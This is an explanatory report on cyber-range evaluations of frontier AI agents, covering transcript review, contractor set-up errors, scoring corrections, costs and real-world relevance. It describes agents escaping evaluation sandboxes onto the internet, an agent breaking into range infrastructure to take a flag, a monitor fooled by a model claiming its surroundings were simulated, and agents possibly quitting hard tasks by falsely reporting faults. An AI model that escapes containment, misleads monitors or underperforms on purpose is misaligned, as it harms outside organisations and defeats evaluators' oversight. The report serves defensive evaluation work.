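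One objection is that agents will use the option to avoid hard work. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours, and an agent could easily have decided during a run that long that the range was impossible. Its score would then understate what it could do, which is a serious error in a test meant to rule out dangerous abilities.

Evaluators can reduce this problem by checking an agent's report of a fault before they accept it. A program tests the targets. If they work, the agent receives that result and continues. If one is down, the run ends and doesn't count. On a range with a planted attack path, the program can also replay the reference solution on a fresh copy with the same configuration. Evaluators should publish how often agents asked to stop because of a fault and how often the fault was real.

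### After the runs: reading the transcripts

Evaluators have to review failed runs as well as successful ones. The seven runs in Anthropic's four incidents apparently produced no flag, so a review of successful runs alone would have missed them all. Successful runs can also involve configuration errors, as when o1-preview got a flag from a broken challenge. For each flag, the reviewer records how the agent got it: by the planned path, through an unplanned weakness, through the range's infrastructure, from a ready-made answer, or by going outside the scope.

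People can do this for 20 runs, but not for as many as laboratories produce. At ten minutes each, the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's July review would take one person about 23,500 hours, or nearly 12 working years. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and had identified three incidents by the next day.

It did this with what Anthropic calls an agentic search, in which an AI agent looks through the material. The search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed them in August, while assembling transcripts for METR, and found the January incident among them. A review should start from a complete list of runs, because reading more carefully doesn't help with transcripts that were left out.

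The wider search that followed first used a filter to keep only transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. This discarded about 98% of the transcripts, and Claude read the remaining 9.2 million. The search found all four known incidents again, which is a useful but small test of the method. Evaluators can make the test stricter by adding transcripts with deliberate faults and counting how many the search finds.

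Incidents this rare are hard to find even when the model reading the transcripts is accurate. If Claude had wrongly flagged one transcript in 1,000, people would have had to check about 9,200 false alarms to find seven genuine cases. Evaluators can reduce false alarms by making the model less sensitive, but it will then miss more genuine cases.

Reviewing only a sample of transcripts takes fewer resources but is much less effective. Before the incidents, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts. Six of the 141,006 runs in the July review contained an incident. A random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of the six, and a 10% sample about a 47% chance. The open connection probably left traces in more than six runs, so a reviewer looking for signs of internet access would have had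 a better chance of finding the problem. Evaluators can also improve their chances by reading at least a few transcripts from every environment.

What an agent writes can also mislead whoever reviews its transcript. Anthropic tested an existing monitor that reviews transcripts after the run, and it flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model had written that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor treated this claim as true. When the model's reasoning was removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. But the same monitor caught the internal research model mainly because that model had written about the harm it was doing. Evaluators should run the review both with and without the agent's reasoning.

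In a review of its training environments, Anthropic found that staff had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from automated monitors as false alarms, which left faulty environments in use for longer. A second person could check a sample of the dismissed warnings.

AISI used both automated scanning and expert reading to review its 122 runs. It said in August that it was also auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour, but did not say how many transcripts this involved.

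### A dead file server on the example network

Suppose evaluators run an agent on the example network 20 times in a row. They replay the reference solution before the first run, and it works. After run 12, the file server's disk fills up. The server still responds to requests, but it no longer opens any documents, so nobody can find the administrator's password. The evaluators have no health check that would detect this.

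The checking program counts six flags in 20 runs, and the evaluators report a 30% success rate. Then they read the transcripts and find that five flags came from the first 12 runs, all by the planted path. The sixth came from run 17, in which the agent broke into the software that runs the range. In the other seven runs after the 12th, the agent got no further than the staff laptop.

The evaluators declare runs 13 to 20 void, including run 17. They repair the server, replay the reference solution and repeat all eight runs. This time the agent gets the flag by the planted path in four of them.

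| Calculation | Flags | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first reported | 6 of 20 | 30% | 15–52% |
| Affected runs removed | 5 of 12 | 42% | 19–68% |
| Affected runs repeated | 9 of 20 | 45% | 26–66% |

The correction raises the agent's score by 50%. If another model had scored 8 of 20 on a working range, the correction would move this agent from behind that model to ahead of it, although either gap could be due to chance.

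The evaluators have to repeat run 17 along with the seven failures, or they would keep its one false success. They should also decide in advance to repeat each affected run once, so that they can't keep repeating it until they like the result.

Replaying the reference solution before every run would have revealed the fault before run 13, and the evaluators would have lost nothing. Checking only that the server was switched on would have missed the fault, because that check would have passed all 20 times.

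When evaluators publish the correction, they should describe the fault, list the affected runs and give the original and corrected scores. AISI disclosed the router error on Zero Energy, and Anthropic has publicly corrected its account of the incidents. On 10 September, for instance, it changed its figure for how long the malicious package had been available from about 90 minutes to less than an hour. But its posts on the incidents contain no corrected capability scores, so readers can't tell whether the faults affected any of its published results.

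### Dividing the work between laboratory and contractor

In the tests that went wrong at Irregular, Anthropic supplied a prompt saying there was no internet access, but Irregular supplied an environment that had it. The prompt and the environment could each have passed a separate inspection. Anthropic says neither company knew about the error until July.

This kind of mismatch would be easier to find if the laboratory and the contractor both signed a written description of the set-up. The description should state the permitted targets, the starting position, the network access and how long each target stays up, and name the person who verifies each item. The laboratory also has to show the contractor the final prompt, so that the contractor can test every factual statement in it.

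Anthropic says it is approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible. This is sensible for a company that hands over an unreleased model without its filters, but Anthropic can't inspect every router in someone else's building, so it depends on the contractor's records.

A column in SC Media, a security publication, argues in 2026 that customers should write three duties into their contracts:

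- **Keep a dated record of every run.** It should include the version of the environment, the network rules actually in force, the targets, the model and its safeguards, and where the evidence is stored.
- **Report faults in shared infrastructure.** The contractor should tell every customer whose runs passed through the faulty part, even if it discovered the fault while working for somebody else.
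- **Trace old runs on request.** If a fault comes to light later, the customer can ask which of its past runs were affected and get an answer.

Suppose a contractor discovers in June that one version of its file server stops opening documents after a day. The contractor can use these records to tell a customer from March which runs used that version. Without them, somebody has to reconstruct the history from whatever logs still exist, and the customer may never learn that its score of 30% should have been 45%.

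The time taken to notify OpenAI varied between the July incidents. Anthropic told Irregular about its findings on 27 July, and Irregular notified OpenAI of the incident with OpenAI's models two days later. AISI detected its own incident on 28 July and told OpenAI six days later, on 3 August, the day before both organisations published. A contract can set a deadline for notification.

Better records might also settle whether the incidents had a single cause. According to SC Media, Irregular traced its customers' disclosures to the same issue in one evaluation scenario. Anthropic wrote in July that each of its three incidents involved a different fictional scenario. Both accounts can be right if Irregular uses "scenario" for the shared environment and Anthropic uses it for the story told to the agent. A list of the affected runs, with the version and network rules for each, would show whether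 one fault lasted from January to July or several came one after another.

The column is one contributor's opinion, and no one has yet shown that such clauses work. They can't restore deleted logs, and a contractor under time pressure may keep poor records despite its contract. Still, a careful contractor would want most of what the proposal requires anyway, to use in its own investigations.

### What the four organisations say they have changed

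| Organisation | Changes it reports | Work it had announced but not reported finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Live monitor that blocks actions, stronger isolation for high-risk internal cyber tests, written practices for outside evaluators | Repairing remaining faults in its sandboxes, making its later reviews harder to mislead |
| AISI | Tighter control of internet access, live monitoring, a review of how it designs tests (all still under way in August, reported as done on 1 October) | Audit of past evaluations, further checks that tasks are solvable |
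| OpenAI | None to its outside testing in its August statement | Review of scope, isolation, monitoring, rules for stopping and notification in outside tests |
| Irregular | Repaired configuration, added safeguards, work on set-up documents, sharing of evidence and renewed checks of its environments | White paper on containment and safe testing |

Anthropic has made the most specific changes. It also scanned its recent internal evaluations and found various configuration errors that models had used. None had led to a break-in outside the sandbox, but they show that the problem was not confined to contractors. Anthropic has resumed outside cyber evaluations under the new practices and says it follows them itself.

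Irregular's changes are harder to assess because most of the details come second-hand, from OpenAI and SC Media. Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code* quotes the company saying that more capable models need "more carefully controlled" testing environments. That is true, but customers can't tell from it which controls Irregular now has.

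All the entries in the table are based on the organisations' own statements. Their August announcements don't mention any outside tests of the new controls. METR's agreement with Anthropic is to investigate the incidents, which could explain what went wrong but not necessarily show that the repairs work. AISI also planned a review by METR, but in August the two were still settling its scope. A fairly simple outside check would be for an independent tester to introduce a few harmless faults into a range, such as a dead server or an open connection to a dummy address, and count how many the evaluators notice.

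### Cost, and ranges without a known solution

Most pre-run checks take little time once somebody has written the scripts. A ten-minute replay would add about 1% to a 15.4-hour run. The eight wasted runs on the example network would cost about $1,340 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price on Zero Energy, and repeating them one after another would take five days.

Letting the model search for a way out of the sandbox takes much longer. Irregular says that its evaluations typically last 48 to 72 hours, so one day of this testing would use a third to a half of that time. The laboratory would have to give evaluators the model earlier, or they would have to do fewer runs and accept a less certain score.

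Evaluators cannot replay a solution on a range like Zero Energy, where nobody knows one beforehand, but they can still check the range against its plans. They can confirm that each service works, that each protection is switched on and that forbidden connections fail. They can also test the last step by logging in as the administrator of the research domain, retrieving the flag and submitting it. This would show that the flag exists and that the checking program accepts it.

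They can't establish whether a route connects the start to the goal. If every model fails on such a range, the evaluators should report that nobody has solved it and that it may be unsolvable.

Evaluators who don't have time for every check should first confirm that the range blocks forbidden connections, because they can't undo a break-in at a company that never agreed to take part. If a server failure spoils a run, they can repeat it.

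## What does a solved range show about attacks on real organisations?

If evaluators have made all these checks and a model still solves the range in every run, they know what the model can do on that network. A real organisation's network differs in many ways, some of which would make an attack harder and some easier.

### Which way the differences point

The table applies to Zero Energy, AISI's hardened range. "Overstates" means the result makes the model look more dangerous to real organisations than it is.

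| Condition in the test | Likely effect on the result |
|---|---|
| No security team responding to alerts | Overstates, because nobody shuts the agent out |
| Small network | Either way: the agent has less to search, but also fewer weak points to find |
| No cloud identity services (outside systems that check employees' logins) | Either way, because attacking them takes different skills |
| No real users | Either way: nobody notices odd behaviour, but nobody makes mistakes that help the agent |
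| One narrow goal | Overstates, if readers take it for a complete attack |
| Misuse filters switched off | Overstates what people can do with the public version |
| Limited budget, simple scaffold, no human helper | Understates |

The lack of a security team is probably the most important difference between the range and a real organisation. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took just over five hours, so a team that shut the intruder out within five hours would have stopped all 12 runs. The median run took 15.4 hours, so a team that needed that long would have been too late in about half of them. But the model didn't need to hurry or hide in the range, so its times against a real team could be quite different.

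A model that solves a range might not be very good at hiding its attacks. In Irregular's September tests, GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 52% on narrow tasks about evading detection, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. Astra reached 100% on the other two kinds of narrow task, network attacks and exploiting software flaws.

The effect of the network's size is harder to judge, because large networks accumulate old machines that nobody maintains. These machines can make an attacker's best route harder to find, but one of them may also provide that route.

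Help Net Security quotes AISI as saying that a network without any cloud services "is unusual today". AISI has some separate evidence about the cloud from its test in which agents searched a test copy of its research platform. The agents started with an ordinary researcher's access, so the test shows that a model can find a route to protected data within a cloud system, but not that it can break into one from outside.

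The goal on Zero Energy was to get one administrator's password hash. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), AISI says the results don't show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or cause harm in a live network. After getting the hash, a thief would still have to find the valuable research and copy it out. Administrator rights make that much easier, so this untested step is probably a smaller obstacle than the initial break-in, which was also untested.

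OpenAI responded that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public model has stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. In OpenAI's own tests with prompts designed to get around the safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The 8.5% that GPT-6 Astra did not refuse would still face separate filters and account monitoring. An attacker would have to avoid both for the whole attack, which on Zero Energy usually took many hours.

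AISI's claim that the results are a minimum is most convincing when it comes to human help. Two models solved the range in every completed run, so a larger budget couldn't raise their success rate there, though it might help them on a harder network. A human could make more difference, for instance by obtaining a first login or redirecting a stuck agent. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, although many criminals would presumably use them that way.

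### OpenAI's Critical threshold

A laboratory has to decide what precautions to take before anyone has measured all these effects. OpenAI's policy sets out two ways for a model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026):

- **Exploits.** Without human intervention, the model can find previously unknown flaws and build working attacks on them, at every level of severity, in many hardened critical systems in real use.
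- **Complete attacks.** Given only a general goal, the model can devise a new strategy for attacking hardened targets and carry it out from beginning to end.

Either is enough. OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra at this level on 1 September 2026, three months before AISI published its Zero Energy results. The evidence it described then was about exploits. After the model's perfect score on ExploitBench, OpenAI worried that it might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious browser flaws that had become public more recently. GPT-6 Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws in the process.

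In assessments led by human experts, the model also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account. OpenAI doesn't say how much the experts guided it, which matters because the definition requires the model to work without human intervention.

A range is better suited to testing for complete attacks. Zero Energy matches some parts of that definition better than others:

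| Part of the definition | What happened on Zero Energy |
|---|---|
| Only a general goal | The models received the objective and nothing else |
| A new strategy | AISI had planted no route, and the models did original research to find one |
| Hardened targets | One target, with strong defences but some Windows protections switched off and nobody responding |
| From beginning to end | The router error let the models skip the break-in |

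The result is therefore strong evidence for the first two parts and weaker evidence for the others. AISI reasonably considers its findings consistent with OpenAI's rating, but they would not establish the rating by themselves.

OpenAI can take precautions before it has proof, as it did with GPT-5.4. It had already delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development when it thought only that the model might be Critical. A range result that doesn't test the break-in is still a good reason to strengthen safeguards, but a public claim that the model can breach hardened companies needs more evidence.

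### Why Irregular and AISI found different limits

Irregular concluded in September that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. In December, AISI reported that the same model had solved Zero Energy.

Apart from this finding, the models did well in Irregular's tests. On FrontierCyber, Irregular's collection of challenges on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

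| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones, so the predicted difficulty is only a rough guide. GPT-6 Astra averaged 59% on Irregular's long attack scenarios, compared with 27% for the older model, and solved nine of the ten at least once.

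The previously unknown flaws the model found were in products that many people use. One, in a widely used database system, let an attacker run commands on the server, even in the latest version. Another let an app on an up-to-date phone change or delete text messages that it had permission only to read. A third let the model run its own code inside a common browser, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, the barrier that keeps a compromised page away from the rest of the computer. An attacker would need another flaw to get past the sandbox.

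Both organisations can be right, because they used "hardened" for different things. Someone attacking a single product with all its protections on has to defeat each one in the way. A hardened network also has many protections, but an agent needs only one route through its many services, accounts and machines, and can avoid the strongest machine if another leads to the same place.

The test conditions also differed. Irregular used current products, while AISI's systems lacked recent updates and some Windows protections, and the router error gave the agent a head start. Zero Energy might therefore not count as "fully hardened" by Irregular's standard. Progress between models can't explain the difference in results, since both organisations tested GPT-6 Astra, although they may have had slightly different versions of it.

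Irregular's conclusion is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's report that the model broke out of a hardened browser. The experts may have helped, or Irregular may have chosen tougher targets. If the experts' help explains the difference, Irregular's result would understate the danger from people who use the model, because a skilled criminal could provide similar help.

### What the National Cyber Security Centre concluded

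The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded to AISI's results on the day they were published, in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, calls the result a significant step up but warns against reading it as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today. He also says it is not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

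KBY Technologies quotes Haigh as saying it is "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise a proportion of UK company networks, particularly those that don't meet Cyber Essentials or the Cyber Assessment Framework, two sets of British security standards. One simulated network can't show what that proportion is, so the claim must rest mainly on what the NCSC knows about the security of British companies. Haigh notes that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real networks. If so, a model that can take over Zero Energy from inside can probably take over many of those networks too, if it gets in and nobody stops it.

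He expects such attacks would probably be detectable. That makes the speed of the response decisive, which is why the NCSC advises continuous monitoring and rehearsing for incidents. Its first piece of advice is to remove systems from the internet if they don't need to be there. Keeping a model out becomes more important if it can do the rest of the attack cheaply. Haigh acknowledges that none of the advice is new, but he thinks any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date.

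The NCSC also cites an AISI estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 4 to 6 months. GPT-6 Astra became available in September 2026, so on that estimate an open model of similar ability would arrive between January and March 2027. Haigh says only that this will probably happen during 2027. The less precise date is sensible, because AISI's July comparison found that open models were further behind on The Last Ones than on narrow tasks.

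When such a model appears, AISI's tests without safeguards will be much closer to real attack conditions. Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model without the developer's filters or account monitoring, and can retrain it to refuse less.

### Is a human expert cheaper?

AISI's April results for Claude Mythos Preview started an argument about whether the ability was worth the money. In *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, Rob Bowley calculated that a human expert would do the job more cheaply and reliably, and at least as fast. He estimated that one attempt by the model at The Last Ones cost $880. The model completed the range in three of ten attempts, so he expected each success to take three or four attempts and cost about $2,900 to $3,500. A human who needed 14 hours at $125 to $190 an hour would cost $1,750 to $2,625.

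The cost given for the human expert depends on an estimate that AISI has since replaced. For 20 hours of work, the expert would cost $2,500 to $3,800, about as much as the model.

The $880 is also probably too high. Bowley started from an Opus 4.6 run that used 100 million tokens and cost about $80. Mythos Preview cost five times as much per token, which brings the total to about $400. He then added more because he thought the harder steps would need more tokens. But AISI stopped every attempt at 100 million tokens, so an attempt could cost more than about $400 only if the model used a more expensive mix of tokens.

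| Model and range | Cost per attempt | Completed | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, Bowley's estimate | $880 | 3 of 10 | $2,900–3,500 |
| The same, with AISI's token limit | about $400 | 3 of 10 | about $1,330 |
| Later checkpoint, with the same limit | about $400 | 6 of 10 | about $670 |
| GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy | $429 (median) | 11 of 11 | about $429 |
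| GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy | $168 (median) | 12 of 12 | about $168 |

The model was already cheaper than Bowley's expert in April with the token limit, although three successes in ten attempts are too few to estimate the cost per success precisely. If the true success rate had been 11%, the lower end of the interval, each success would have cost about $3,600.

The December prices leave much less doubt. At Bowley's rates, $168 buys 53 to 81 minutes of an expert's time. Even if GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were only 76%, a success would cost about $220, or less than two hours of an expert's time. An expert is unlikely to take over Zero Energy that quickly, since the specialists who reviewed its design found no complete route. Bowley's argument was a reasonable warning against the excitement in April, but it no longer holds for the best models on tests like this one.

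Reliability has changed as well. Bowley assumed that the human would succeed every time, which nobody had tested, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. Whether speed has changed is less clear. The median time of 15.4 hours is about two working days for a person, but AISI's 20-hour estimate for an expert is for an easier range.

These prices cover only the tokens. An attacker also has to get into the network, set up the agent and obtain a model that doesn't refuse. But an attacker can choose among thousands of organisations and run many attempts at once, which would be difficult with human experts. If only one company in 50 were weak enough for the model to succeed, a successful attack would still cost about $8,400 in tokens, at $168 per attempt.

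The cheapest alternative may be to deceive people rather than use an expert. Bowley points out that the most common successful attacks target people, for instance through phishing, and don't depend on technical sophistication. A criminal who can trick an employee into handing over a password may have little use for a 15-hour attack on the network's defences. Attackers can also combine the two, because phishing can provide the part of the attack that Zero Energy left out.

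### What evidence would narrow the gap

In April, AISI said it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to intrusions. Zero Energy still lacks the real-time responses.

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic APTs*, ran such a test with AI defenders in June. They instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to imitate five known state-linked hacking groups and had it attack two ranges, one modelled on a company and one on a military organisation. An AI defender started 30 minutes earlier, so it could change passwords and tighten firewalls before the attack, then watch for intruders and block them. Each run lasted about six hours.

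The attackers succeeded in all ten runs on the company range, taking over between 2 and 12 machines. On the military range, all ten runs ended with the attackers contained or in a stalemate. This pattern held whichever group the attackers imitated and whichever of two models defended the network.

This doesn't necessarily mean the defenders protected the military range. In earlier work by some of the same researchers, an AI attacker needed about 48 hours to take over a military range with no defender, compared with 4 hours for a company range. The attackers in the June study had about five and a half hours. Balassone and colleagues argue that more time would have changed nothing, because the attackers had run out of promising routes and were repeating the same scans. But they included a defender in every run, so they can't separate the defender's effect from the network's.

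The earlier work did compare runs with and without a defender, but two accounts of it disagree. *Synthetic APTs* gives 0 to 55% as the reduction in the attackers' success rate, while Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* gives it as the success rate with a defender present. Several of the researchers work at Alias Robotics, which sells defensive AI, so an independent repetition would be valuable.

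Defences can help an attacker. In eight of the ten runs on the company range, the attackers took over the defender's management software and used it to control other machines, so evaluators can't assume that every protection they add makes a range harder.

The study's clearest lesson is that a model's result on one network may not predict its result on another. The same model succeeded every time on one network and never on the other. To estimate the proportion of companies that Haigh has in mind, evaluators would need a larger set of networks that resemble real ones in size, age and use of the cloud, including badly maintained ones. They could then report the share of these networks that a model takes over, with and without a team responding to the attack.

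Human teams should attack some of the same ranges, with the same starting position, tools and time limit. This would replace the estimates of 14 or 20 hours with measured times, and show whether people fail as often as models do. Testing a third group, of people working with a model, would measure the help that AISI left out. Evaluators could also compare how quickly defenders detected each kind of attacker, if the defenders didn't know which kind they faced.

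Investigations of real attacks could provide evidence that simulations cannot. TRT Haber reports that an AI-assisted attack on the UK's Department for Work and Pensions in late November left many of its online services unavailable for days. By 1 December the government had not said who was responsible. If investigators report which steps the AI carried out, how the attackers got in and when the defenders first noticed, their findings would help show how far results like those on Zero Energy apply outside a range.
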